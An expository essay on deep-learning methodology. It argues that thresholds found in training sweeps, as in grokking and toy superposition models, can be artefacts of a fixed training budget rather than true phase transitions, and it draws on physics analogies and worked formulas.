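# Mistaking Slow Convergence for a Phase Transition in Deep Learning Experiments

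## Phase transitions, crossovers and training budgets

Deep learning researchers often look for thresholds by training the same neural network many times, changing one setting from run to run, and noting where success begins. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on part of an addition table and tested it on the rest. With 45% of the table, the network learned to fill in the missing sums, but with 40% it had not fully done so when training ended after 150,000 passes through the data. It might have succeeded with a longer run of, say, 1.5 million passes.

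The threshold between 40% and 45% is a property of the network and its task if no amount of further training would help. If the slower run only needed more time, the threshold depends on when training stopped, and longer training would have moved it. A threshold that stays put however long training continues resembles what physicists call a phase transition. Papers on neural networks now use that term freely, sometimes on evidence that fits a threshold dependent on training time just as well.

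### Training a network

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's answers on the training examples are. Each training step nudges every weight to reduce the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the nudge. Experimenters keep some examples, called the validation set, out of training to check whether the network has learned the general rule or only memorised the training answers.

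The weights start at random values set by a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. Runs that differ only in their seed can end differently. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that a tiny network learned addition modulo 10 (addition that wraps round after 9, as a clock does after 12) with only two of ten seeds.

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at each step. In its simplest form the update is

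w ← w − η(g + λw),

where w is a weight, g the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. Where the loss is flat, g is zero and the weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1 it falls to 37% of its size in about 1,000 steps; with λ = 0.01 the same shrinkage takes 100,000. A moderate pull often helps a network to generalise and a strong one can stop it from learning anything. In the modulo-10 experiment, which had no decay when two seeds in ten succeeded, a decay of 0.1 raised the count to nine and a decay of 1.0 cut it to none.

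The training budget is the number of steps an experimenter runs before stopping to measure the result, together with the learning-rate schedule. The definition includes the schedule because many experimenters lower the learning rate during a run. Tian and colleagues, for example, lowered theirs from 0.001 to 0.0001 along a cosine curve. When such a schedule spans the whole run, making the budget ten times larger changes the learning rate at nearly every step, so the longer run is a new experiment rather than a continuation of the old one.

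### The first report of grokking

Grokking is generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues first described it in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights to complete tables of operations such as division modulo 97. In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the table. It answered nearly all the training examples correctly in under 1,000 steps, showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000, and came close to perfect validation accuracy only near step 1,000,000.

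The usual budget in that work was 100,000 steps. For this one run, the team raised it to a million and turned off weight decay to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Under the usual budget, the run would have been recorded as a failure to generalise.

For another task, combining reorderings of five objects, Power and colleagues allowed 500,000 steps and measured how the wait depended on the amount of data. When the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. At that rate, training for ten times as many steps would make up for removing about six percentage points. That is slightly more than the gap between 40% and 45% in the addition experiment, but the tasks and settings differ too much to apply the figure there directly.

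### A magnet near its critical temperature

Iron is magnetic at room temperature because the tiny magnets at its atoms, called spins, mostly point the same way. This alignment disappears above about 770 °C. Temperature is the control parameter here, the quantity an experimenter varies to look for a threshold. The order parameter is the measured quantity that differs between the two sides of the threshold. In iron it is the magnetisation, which is the average alignment of the spins.

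A phase transition is a change in long-run behaviour that becomes singular at one value of the control parameter as the system grows without limit. "Singular" means that the curve of behaviour against the parameter has a jump, a corner or some other point where it isn't smooth. A crossover is a change that may be steep but stays smooth however large the system becomes.

Phase transitions are either first-order or continuous, and a magnet has both kinds. The first-order transition happens below the critical temperature, where the magnetisation jumps from one direction to the other when an outside magnetic field passes through zero and reverses. The continuous transition happens when the magnet is heated slowly with no outside field. The magnetisation then shrinks to zero without a jump, but its curve has a sharp corner at the critical temperature.

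Strictly speaking, no finite magnet has a sharp phase transition. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) gives the argument for the Ising model, in which each spin points up (+1) or down (−1) and neighbours tend to point the same way. An arrangement c with energy H(c) has probability e^(−H(c)/T)/Z at temperature T, where Z is the sum of e^(−H(c)/T) over all arrangements. N spins have 2^N arrangements, so Z is a finite sum of smooth positive terms. Its logarithm is therefore smooth, and so is the magnetisation, which is a derivative of that logarithm. Only an infinite sum can produce a break. *Theories of Matter* (Kadanoff, 2010) calls the general result the "extended singularity theorem": a sharp transition occurs only if something is infinite, usually the size of the system. At a meeting in 1937, physicists could not agree on whether a sum like Z could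 explain a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

Two cases with exact solutions show that a steep curve proves little. In the first, N spins are locked together so that they all point the same way, in a field h measured relative to the temperature. The magnetisation is tanh(Nh). At h = 0.01 it is 0.01 for one spin, 0.76 for a hundred and practically 1 for ten thousand. The slope at zero field equals N, so the curve steepens without limit as N grows and becomes a jump when N is infinite.

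Now put the spins in a line, each coupled to its neighbours with strength K. For an infinitely long line the magnetisation is

m = sinh h / √(sinh² h + e^(−4K)).

With K = 2, the magnetization rises from −0.94 at h = −0.05 to +0.94 at h = +0.05, which would look like a jump on most plots. But it is a crossover, because the slope at zero field is e^(2K), about 55, and adding spins hardly changes that slope once the line is much longer than 55 spins. Distinguishing a crossover from a phase transition requires curves at several sizes, which is the idea behind finite-size scaling.

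Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, applies the same requirement to neural networks. Anyone who claims a sharp change must specify a sequence of models of increasing size and the ability they measure, then show that the smooth curves of the finite models approach a limit with a sharp feature. "Size" could mean the width of the network or the size of the addition table, and whether the limit has a sharp feature may depend on which is used.

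### Two claims under one name

In machine learning, "phase transition" refers to two different claims. The first is that some measurement changes suddenly during a single run when plotted against training steps. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) uses the term for the abrupt switch from memorisation to generalisation. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, apply it to a language model with 3.6 million weights trained on Shakespeare. Several statistics of the model's words shifted together early in training, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual.

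The other claim is that, across many runs, the final result changes suddenly as a control parameter varies. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained networks in 384 configurations on modular arithmetic and reported a "sharp phase boundary" at a weight decay of about 1.0, separating networks that grokked from those that did not.

It is easy to use the same words for both claims. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) notes that earlier papers used "memorization" and "comprehension" for regions of a diagram over training settings, and it also uses these words for stages of a single run. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) distinguishes dynamical transitions, which happen during training, from Bayesian transitions, which happen in the probability distribution over weights given the data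 as the number of examples grows. Training time plays no part in the Bayesian transitions, so whether a dynamical transition has a Bayesian counterpart has to be checked case by case.

A sudden change within a run is not created by the training budget, since it would still have occurred if training had continued for longer. It is not a phase transition by the physicist's definition either, because a network in the middle of a change is not in its long-run state. A threshold across runs could more easily be an artifact of the budget. The plot has no axis for training time and shows each network only at its last step, so a failed point may be a network that would never learn or one that needed twice as long.

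Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, drew diagrams of this second type, with learning rate on one axis and weight decay on the other, and wrote the budget into the labels:

| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Less than 1,000 steps between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | yes |
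| Grokking | yes | yes | no |
| Memorisation | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

By these criteria the division run of Power and colleagues, the standard picture of grokking, counts as memorisation.

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues also argue for a threshold that no training budget could remove. They model a network that represents each number as a point and learns addition from a sample of sums. Two training sums with the same total, such as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, constrain the positions of four points relative to one another. Enough of these constraints force the points into an evenly spaced line, which lets the network work out sums outside the sample. With less than about 40% of the sums, the constraints usually leave the arrangement undetermined. In their model, the line then forms at a rate of zero, so extra training steps would not help. Their test used a table of only 55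 sums, which leaves open whether the change sharpens as the table grows.

### The inference in question

The reasoning that leads from a sweep of runs to a claimed phase transition usually goes unstated. Written out, it has three premises:

1. Runs with the control parameter above a certain value succeed by step T.
2. Runs with the control parameter below that value fail by step T.
3. At step T, every run is in its long-run state.
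4. Therefore long-run behaviour changes at that value.

The first two premises report what the experimenter saw. The third is an assumption, and it is the one in question. (Even with all three in hand, the change could still be a crossover, because nothing in the list mentions size.)

Power and colleagues slip from the second premise to the third within two sentences. For some operations, including x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, their networks failed to generalise "within the allowed optimization budget" whatever share of the table they were trained on, up to 95%. In the next sentence, they call these models "converged" and conclude that the models found no real patterns in the data. They may well have been right about this operation. But their only evidence of convergence is that the networks failed to generalise, and the budget was too small to have shown their own most famous result.

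The boundary that Kataria reports is open to the same doubt. The paper also fits a formula in which the time before grokking begins scales as weight decay to the power −0.64. The formula has no break at a weight decay of 1.0, and under it, halving the decay lengthens the wait by a factor of only about 1.6. The failed configurations may follow a different law, or they may have needed more training to grok.

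Other recent papers word their findings so as not to rely on the third premise. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that runs without weight decay "do not generalize within the budget", which was 15,000 epochs (passes through the training data). *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) places what it calls a "finite-time boundary" midway between the last learning rate at which the model memorised and the first at which it grokked. The stronger reading has become common elsewhere. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) says that work in 2025 and 2026 converged on treating grokking as a quantitative phase transition.

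The problem gets worse when the training budget changes along with the control parameter. In a larger sweep, Tian and colleagues labelled cells by final accuracy while they enlarged the dataset from about 4,700 training examples to about two million. They also cut the number of epochs from 150,000 to 2,000, and their batch sizes imply that the number of training steps fell from 150,000 to roughly 62,000. Confused cells, where the network could not even fit its training data, became common on the larger datasets. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the extra constraints that more data impose, but training for fewer steps on a harder problem would also tend to produce confused cells.

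The third premise can fail even when the training loss is low. Zhao divides the distance between a real network and its ideal limit into three errors: one from limited data, one from limited model size, and an "optimization gap" from training that stopped before reaching the lowest loss. In grokking, validation accuracy can still rise substantially when the training loss has only a tiny amount left to fall. When Tian and colleagues reproduced the effect with half of the addition table, training accuracy reached 100% around epoch 1,000. The training loss then fell slowly from about 0.002 to 0.0002 while validation accuracy rose to nearly 99%.

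The premise can also fail above the threshold. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained without weight decay that generalised and then lost the ability much later in the same run. With a weight decay of 0.01, accuracy dipped slightly after grokking and then stayed near its peak for a long time.

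## How a fixed training budget produces a threshold

Suppose that every run in a sweep would succeed with enough training, and that the runs differ only in how much they need. Let g be the control parameter and τ(g) the relaxation time, the number of steps a run needs to come close to its long-run state. If the experimenter stops every run at step T, the runs with τ(g) below T have succeeded and the others have not. The border between them is the apparent threshold g*(T), which solves

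τ(g*) = T.

This doesn't require τ to have a jump, a corner or an infinity anywhere. A curve that climbs smoothly from a hundred steps to a billion crosses the level T once, and a plot of success against g shows a step at the crossing. How far the step moves when T changes depends on how steep the curve is there:

dg*/d(ln T) = 1 / (d(ln τ)/dg).

Where τ rises steeply, even a large change in budget moves the threshold only slightly, so researchers can easily mistake the threshold for a fixed property of the system.

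*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) uses a fixed training budget to define a "critical learning rate". A learning rate succeeds if runs with three different seeds all converge within 50,000 steps, and fails otherwise. On the largest version of the task, 0.001 succeeded and 0.002 failed, which puts the critical value at about 0.0014. But the same page lists a convergence time of 68,350 steps at 0.002, so that rate might well have succeeded with a budget of 100,000 steps. The paper describes the convergence time as diverging near the boundary, but the time at 0.002 is only 6.3 times the time at 0.001, a rise that a smooth curve could easily produce.

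The same effect occurs in glass. A liquid that cools fast enough to avoid crystallising becomes steadily more viscous until it no longer flows on any human timescale. According to *Theoretical perspective on the glass transition and amorphous materials* (2010), the time its molecules need to rearrange grows by a factor of 10¹⁴ while the temperature falls by about a third of its value at melting. *Supercooled Liquids for Pedestrians* (2009) defines the glass transition temperature as the point where the relaxation time exceeds the time available for the experiment, and remarks that the glass transition "is not a 'transition' at all". In a simulation, as in training, the available time is a number of steps. In *Glass and polycrystal states in a lattice spin model* it was 10,000 steps, which put the model's glass transition at a temperature of 1.25 in the model's units, and more steps would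 have given a lower temperature.

### Three laws of slowing

Whether g* settles down as the budget grows depends on the shape of τ(g). The table gives the apparent threshold for three formulas.

| Budget T | τ = 1000 × 2^g | τ = 1000 × g^(−2) | τ = 1000 × \|g − 10\|^(−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6.6 | 0.100 | 9.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 0.032 | 9.97 |
| 10,000,000 | 13.3 | 0.010 | 9.99 |

The first formula describes exponential slowing, in which each unit of g doubles the training a run needs. The threshold is g* = log₂(T/1000), which rises by about 3.3 for every tenfold increase in budget. A large enough budget would reach any value of g, though g = 20 already takes about a billion steps. Power and colleagues measured waits that follow this pattern on their reordering task. Over the narrow range they tried, the wait grew by a roughly constant percentage for each percentage point of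 data removed.

Glass follows a similar law when its molecules have to cross an energy barrier of fixed height, with the transition temperature shifting with the logarithm of the cooling rate. *The length and time scales of water's glass transitions* (2013) predicts that water's apparent transition moves by more than 50 K between cooling rates of 10 and 10⁸ K per minute. That is about 7 K for each tenfold change, so doubling the cooling rate would shift the transition by roughly 2 K, which a laboratory could easily miss.

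In the second formula, the process is slow when g is small, as with weight decay. For a general power law, τ proportional to g^(−a), the threshold falls by a factor of 10^(1/a) for every tenfold increase in budget. That factor is 10 for a = 1 and 3.2 for a = 2, and would be about 37 for Kataria's fitted exponent of 0.64. These thresholds crowd together near zero on a linear axis and can seem to be settling, but on a logarithmic axis they move by equal steps. Zero is a real limit, since τ becomes infinite at g = 0, but only because the process needs some weight decay to run at all. Any positive amount is enough with sufficient training, so a reported boundary at 0.1 reflects the training budget.

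The third formula has a true critical point at g = 10, where the relaxation time is infinite (physicists call this critical slowing down). The threshold is √(1000/T) below 10, so each tenfold increase in budget cuts that distance by a factor of 3.2. Above the critical point, runs converge to a failed state, most of them quickly. At g = 10.5, for example, a run settles in 4,000 steps and more training changes nothing. Under exponential slowing, by contrast, runs fail only because training stops before they converge.

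Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, derived a threshold of this third kind for small networks that have to find hidden directions in random data. Their control parameter is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. For a single neuron learning the square of the input's component along one direction, they predict a threshold of about 6.0, which matches their simulations in up to 4,000 dimensions. Just above the threshold, the feature of the loss surface that drives learning fades away, so the training time before test error drops grows and the drop becomes hard to observe. A short budget would therefore place the threshold too high, and longer training would bring it down towards 6.0 and no further. (Their proof covers the shape of the loss surface early in training. The step from there to what a long run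 eventually learns is a heuristic argument that simulations support.)

The relaxation time depends on the network as well as the task. *The critical slowing down in training diffusion models* (Del Bono, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn to generate configurations of a magnet-like system at its critical point. With one linear layer, which can represent the exact solution, training time grows as L², where L is the system's side length. Adding a second linear layer reduces the growth to log L. Going from L = 100 to L = 1,000 multiplies the training time by 100 with one layer and by about 1.5 with two. A sweep over L with a fixed training budget could easily show a maximum system size that the one-layer network can learn, and no maximum for the two-layer network.

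### Chance and the width of the threshold

So far we have assumed that each value of g has a single relaxation time. In real runs, the relaxation time at a given g varies from seed to seed, so the step becomes a slope.

The simplest assumption is that an unfinished run has the same small probability, 1/τ(g), of succeeding at every step, so that τ is now the average wait. Crystals start to form in a cooled liquid in much this way, and *Supercooled Liquids for Pedestrians* compares the process to tossing a biased coin. The probability of T failures in a row is (1 − 1/τ)^T, which is very close to e^(−T/τ) when τ is large. The share of runs that succeed within the budget is therefore

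P = 1 − exp(−T/τ(g)).

At the apparent threshold, where τ = T, this gives 63%. Success is at 90% where τ = T/2.30 and at 10% where τ = 9.49T, so τ has to grow by a factor of about 21.9 between the two. Under exponential slowing, that takes log₂21.9, or about 4.5 units of g, whatever the budget:

| Budget T | 90% succeed at g = | 10% succeed at g = | Width | Width divided by g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
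| 100,000 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 0.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.8 | 13.2 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 10,000,000 | 12.1 | 16.5 | 4.5 | 0.33 |

The last column shows the effect of rescaling the horizontal axis so that every threshold is at 1. The fall then looks twice as sharp at ten million steps as at a hundred thousand, and the rescaled curve approaches a perfect step as the budget grows. This sharpening comes only from dividing by a larger g*. On the original axis, a larger budget moves the curve to the right without changing its shape.

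The power law can mislead even without rescaling. With τ = 1000 × g^(−2), the rise from 10% to 90% success spans 0.12 in g at T = 100,000 and 0.012 at T = 10,000,000. On a logarithmic axis, the width stays the same, a factor of 4.7 in g. Visible sharpening does not prove a transition, because a smooth τ can also produce it.

The figure of 4.5 depends on assuming a constant success rate. If every run first goes through a long preparatory stage that takes about the same time for each seed, the waits vary less and the fall is narrower. The width of the fall still stays constant under exponential slowing, as long as all the waits grow in proportion to τ.

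Coarse sampling also hides the slope. An experimenter who tries g = 0, 5, 10 and 15 with a budget of 100,000 steps will probably see success at 0 and 5 and failure at 10 and 15. Running a few seeds per setting doesn't help much. *Marginals Before Conditionals* requires success on all three seeds, so a setting where each run has an 80% chance of converging fails about half the time.

### Repeating the sweep at several budgets

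One test that follows from the formula for g* is to repeat the whole sweep at three or more budgets spaced by a constant factor, such as 10⁵, 10⁶ and 10⁷ steps, and plot the apparent threshold against the logarithm of the budget. A threshold that shifts by the same amount each time points to exponential slowing, while one that changes by the same ratio points to a power law towards zero. A critical point would produce shifts that shrink as the threshold approaches a non-zero value. Two budgets can't separate these cases, since a single shift fits all of them.

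Three thresholds are enough for a rough estimate of the limit. In the critical example, they move by 0.068 and then by 0.022, and the second step is 0.316 times the first. If that ratio holds, the remaining steps add up to 0.022 × 0.316/(1 − 0.316) = 0.010. Adding this to the last threshold, 9.99, gives an estimated limit of 10.00.

Angelini, Avila-González and colleagues ran a test of this kind outside deep learning in *Algorithmic thresholds in combinatorial optimization depend on the time scaling* (2025). They studied 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for N variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. The problem gets harder as the number of conditions per variable grows. Their algorithm, simulated annealing, makes random changes and accepts bad ones less and less often as it runs. When they let the running time grow as N², the algorithm stopped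 succeeding at 4.03 to 4.045 conditions per variable, depending on the constant multiplying N². When they let it grow as N³, the algorithm stopped succeeding at 4.11.

At both time scalings, the fall in success became steeper as N increased, and the curves for different N crossed at one point. Physicists normally take such a crossing as good evidence of a transition, but this one moved when the algorithm had more time. It did not keep moving, though. A separate estimate from problems with 100,000 variables also gives 4.11 as the limit for any polynomial running time, and Angelini and colleagues found no gain in going from N³ to N⁴ in the version with four variables per condition. Solutions to large 3-SAT problems exist up to 4.267, so even the settled threshold is a limit of the algorithm. Similarly, a training threshold that no longer depends on the budget could mark the point where one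 optimiser gets stuck and another would not.

The test needs a precise estimate at each budget. In *A Self-Generated Floor on Adam's ε*, Kyo (2026) used Adam, a standard training algorithm, to reconstruct a small hidden matrix without a neural network. The measurements covered some rows much more faintly than others, and Adam failed once they were uneven enough. Kyo repeated the sweep at 60,000, 200,000 and 600,000 steps. With ten seeds, the onset of failure rose from 5.61 to 5.69 and then 6.12, which looks like a drift. With twenty seeds, it rose from 5.60 to 5.76 and then fell to 5.56. At the longest budget, sets of five seeds drawn from the twenty gave onsets from about 5.1 to 6.3.

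In runs of up to ten million steps, the errors of the stalled cases kept shrinking slowly, following a power law. Kyo also switched twelve stalled runs from Adam to two methods that use the curvature of the loss. One method reached the solution in eleven cases and the other in all twelve, so the solution was reachable from where Adam had been making slow progress. Kyo therefore describes the boundary at 60,000 steps as a "sharp finite-budget crossover".

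The choice of training budgets matters as much as the number of seeds. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a study of how small networks pack many features into few dimensions, reports that the loss had converged by step 30,000 and that training up to 50,000 steps did not change the results. The flat loss curve is some reassurance. But if convergence time doubles with each unit of the control parameter, the longer budget would move a threshold by only 0.7 units, which might not show up on a coarse grid.

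Over a narrow range of budgets, a drifting threshold and a converging one fit the data equally well. In the critical example, budgets of 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 steps give thresholds of 9.900, 9.929 and 9.950. A straight line against log T, which describes a threshold that drifts forever, passes within 0.003 of all three. At a billion steps, the line predicts a threshold of 10.23, well past the critical point. An experimenter would need a grid much finer than 0.01 and a great many seeds to reject the line.

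Research on glass shows how hard this problem can be to resolve. A popular formula, the Vogel–Fulcher–Tammann law, makes the relaxation time infinite at a temperature above absolute zero, which would imply a real transition below the apparent one. Physicists have tested the law on measurements spanning up to 16 powers of ten in relaxation time, as in *Temperature development of glassy alpha-relaxation dynamics determined by broadband dielectric spectroscopy* (2010), whereas a sweep from 10⁴ to 10⁶ training steps covers two. *Little evidence for dynamic divergences in ultraviscous molecular liquids* (2008) examined data for 42 liquids and found no compelling evidence that the time diverges. It may still diverge, because *Probing large viscosities* summarises that work as showing that formulas with and without a divergence fit equally well when the measured range is this small.

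The test is better at ruling out a reported threshold than at establishing one. If the threshold moves by clearly more than its error when the training budget grows tenfold, the reported value depended on the budget. But even if the threshold doesn't move, the true curve may be steep but smooth.

### Why a longer run must be planned as one

The cheapest way to get a longer budget is to load the final weights of the failed runs and continue training. With many common learning-rate schedules, this gives the wrong answer. Cosine decay, for example, sets the learning rate at step t of a run planned for T steps to

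η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T)).

The learning rate starts at η_max and ends at η_min, which is often close to zero. Once the rate is tiny, neither the loss nor weight decay can move the weights much.

The sum of the learning rates over all steps roughly measures how far training can get, and it is a nearly exact measure of the shrinkage due to weight decay. Suppose η_min is 1% of η_max. A run planned to be ten times as long accumulates ten times the sum, but a finished run that continues at η_min until it is ten times as long adds only 18% to its sum. With the floor of one-tenth that Tian and colleagues used, the continued run would reach about 2.6 times the original sum. If progress follows the sum, an exponential threshold that should move by 3.3 units moves by only 0.24 in the run continued at the 1% floor. The experimenter might mistake the threshold for a critical point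 because it barely moves when the budget increases tenfold.

Measurements on larger models also show that the two kinds of run differ. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) notes that training resumed after the end of a cosine schedule performs worse than training planned at the full length. The learning rate can be raised again, but *WSqD* (2026) describes the need for this rewarming as one of the most visible failings of cosine schedules.

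Early checkpoints from one long run can't stand in for runs with shorter budgets. Halfway through a cosine run, the learning rate is still about half its peak, whereas a run planned to end there would have finished its decay. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) compared checkpoints from long language-model runs with separately tuned shorter runs and found that the checkpoints had substantially higher loss. If success means reaching a low loss, using checkpoints makes short budgets look worse than they are and exaggerates the drift in the threshold.

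A warmup-stable-decay schedule comes closer to what the test needs. It holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final stage, so several budgets can share one constant-rate run and branch off at different points. The best constant rate still depends on the length of training, as *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) argues from theory. The best peak rate for a cosine schedule also depends on training length. In *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026), the best peak rate for a model with 125 million weights was 0.008 for runs of 5,000 to 20,000 steps and 0.004 for 40,000 steps. An experimenter must therefore either keep the peak rate fixed, which isolates the effect of time, or retune it at each budget, which shows the best result training can achieve.

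For small networks, the simplest option is to keep the learning rate constant. Every shorter budget is then the first part of the longest run, so recording the step at which each run succeeds gives g*(T) for all budgets at once. However, some networks may never settle. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes the final learning-rate decay as suppressing oscillation across the steep walls of the loss surface, so without it a run can reach the right valley and still miss a strict loss target.

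## Undertraining read as superposition in a toy network

In the sweeps described so far, nobody knew beforehand where the threshold should be. In one case from interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a network represent, part of the answer follows from geometry. A sweep over a small network showed a threshold where none could exist, and longer training removed it.

### More features than dimensions

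A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a picture contains a dog's ear. Many interpretability researchers treat each feature as a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers. A space with m dimensions can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means storing more than m features in m dimensions, using directions that are not all at right angles.

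Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built the standard small model of this. It compresses a list x of n feature values into m numbers, h, and then tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

W is a table of weights whose column W_i is the direction that stores feature i. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, b is a list of adjustable constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each input feature is zero with probability s, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, with errors on more important features counting more.

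The ReLU makes it worthwhile for features to share a dimension. Suppose two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, so that W = [1, −1], with biases of zero. If only the first is active, with value 0.6, then h = 0.6 and the outputs are 0.6 and 0, both correct. The outputs are wrong only when both features are active. For example, values of 0.6 and 0.5 give h = 0.1 and outputs of 0.1 and 0. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement an antipodal pair.

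To measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself, they define its dimensionality as

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²,

where ‖W_i‖ is the length of W_i, Ŵ_i is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i. A dedicated feature, which shares its direction with nothing else, has D_i = 1. Each member of an antipodal pair has D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and a feature the network ignores has D_i = 0.

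### Where sharing starts to pay

Elhage and colleagues first studied networks with two features and one dimension. At each combination of sparsity and relative importance, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The phase diagram had three regions, in which the second feature was ignored, shared the dimension or had it to itself. It resembled a theoretical diagram made by choosing the best of three candidate settings of the weight matrix W at each point.

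When the features are equally important, the border can be worked out by hand. Let p = 1 − s be the probability that a feature is active. A network that stores one feature and outputs a constant for the other has an average loss of p/3 − p²/4. An antipodal pair with zero biases has a loss of 1/3 on average when both features are active and none otherwise, which comes to p²/3. The pair is better when p is below 4/7, or s above 0.43. (Tuning its biases would lower its loss a little and move the border to a slightly smaller s.)

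At the border, the best weights jump from one arrangement to the other, and the lowest achievable loss has a corner. Elhage and colleagues describe this as a first-order phase change. Finite magnets have no such corners above zero temperature, but at zero temperature a magnet is in its lowest-energy arrangement, which can change abruptly at any size. Picking the weights with the lowest loss is the same kind of minimization, so even a network with two features can have a corner. The border is therefore a property of the loss and doesn't depend on training time.

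Trained networks can come close to the threshold calculated by hand. A replication in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found that superposition began where 1/(1 − s) was about 1.7, compared with a calculated 1.75. A second change, to arrangements more crowded than antipodal pairs, came at about 4, or s = 0.75. But such agreement isn't guaranteed. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the theory describes an optimum, while a diagram made from trained networks also depends on whether training reaches one.

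### A cell with a known answer

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, reproduced the diagram on a larger grid. The networks had 20 dimensions and 20, 40, 80 or 160 equally important features. Bal tested each feature count at seven sparsities from 0 to 0.99, with three seeds per combination, and counted a feature as dedicated if D_i was above 0.9 and as superposed if it was between 0.1 and 0.9. The networks trained for 1,500 steps by default.

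With 20 features and 20 dimensions, every feature can have its own dimension and the loss can fall to zero. Overlap has no benefit, so a fully trained network should have only dedicated features at any sparsity. In the first sweep, however, about 8% of features counted as superposed at s = 0.95 and about 82% at s = 0.99. When Bal reran these cells for 8,000 steps, the dedicated fraction was exactly 1.00 for every seed and the loss was close to zero.

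The false result was easy to believe because theory predicts more superposition at higher sparsity, and a plot of the first sweep would have shown superposition taking over between 0.95 and 0.99. More seeds would not have exposed the error, because every seed had the same short training budget. Bal noticed it only because the grid included a row whose correct answer was known beforehand. If the grid had started at 40 features, it would have had no such row, and undertrained cells could have been mistaken for real superposition.

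### What 1,500 steps are worth

Bal's explanation is that the network gets little signal about a rare feature because it seldom appears in the training data. At s = 0.99, each feature is active in one example in a hundred. By that count, 1,500 steps give each feature about as much exposure as 15 steps on dense data, where every feature is active in every example.

| Sparsity s | Examples with a given feature active | Dense steps equivalent to 1,500 | Dense steps equivalent to 8,000 | Examples with a given pair active |
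|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40% | 600 | 3,200 | 16% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 300 | 1,600 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 75 | 400 | 0.25% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 15 | 80 | 0.01% |

Bal's own results show that the count is rough. At s = 0.99, 8,000 steps count as 80 dense steps, almost the same as 1,500 steps at s = 0.95. The two runs should therefore have done about equally well, but the shorter one left 8% of features misclassified and the longer one left none.

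The optimiser is a likely reason. Bal used Adam, which divides the recent average of each weight's gradient (the slope of the loss) by the gradient's recent root-mean-square size. Suppose the gradient is g in a fraction q of steps and zero in the rest. Its average is qg and its root-mean-square size is √q × g, so the average step is √q times full size, compared with q times for plain gradient descent. With one example per step at s = 0.99, √q is 0.1, so 1,500 steps are equivalent to about 150 full-size steps. With a thousand examples per step, nearly every step includes every feature, and Adam cancels most of the slowdown. Bal doesn't give the number of examples per step, so the true figure could be anywhere in that range or outside it.

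Rarity also slows training in a second way. Because of the ReLU, the overlap between two features that point in partly opposite directions does no harm when only one of them is active. The network learns to separate them only from examples where both are active, and at s = 0.99 that is one example in 10,000 for any given pair.

False superposition is therefore hard to detect from the loss. If all 20 features sat in ten antipodal pairs at s = 0.99, the total loss would be 10 × p²/3, or about 0.0003. A network that output only zeros would have a loss of 0.067, two hundred times as much. On an ordinary plot, the loss curve would appear to have reached zero while every feature still had D_i = 1/2.

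The false threshold is an example of the moving threshold τ(g*) = T, with sparsity s as the control parameter g. If the time needed, τ, grows without limit as s approaches 1, a larger training budget T moves the threshold closer to 1 but never removes it. Bal's correction moved it past 0.99, the highest sparsity on the grid. At s = 0.999, 8,000 steps would equal only eight dense steps by the simple count, and the artefact could well return.

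### Cells with no known answer

For 40, 80 and 160 features, no simple argument gives the correct dedicated fraction at each sparsity. Bal writes that the larger budget went "specifically to the affected cells", but elsewhere describes the correction as "sparsity-aware step budgets", which could cover every sparse cell. Bal reports the results for these larger networks without step counts and doesn't compare two budgets for any of them.

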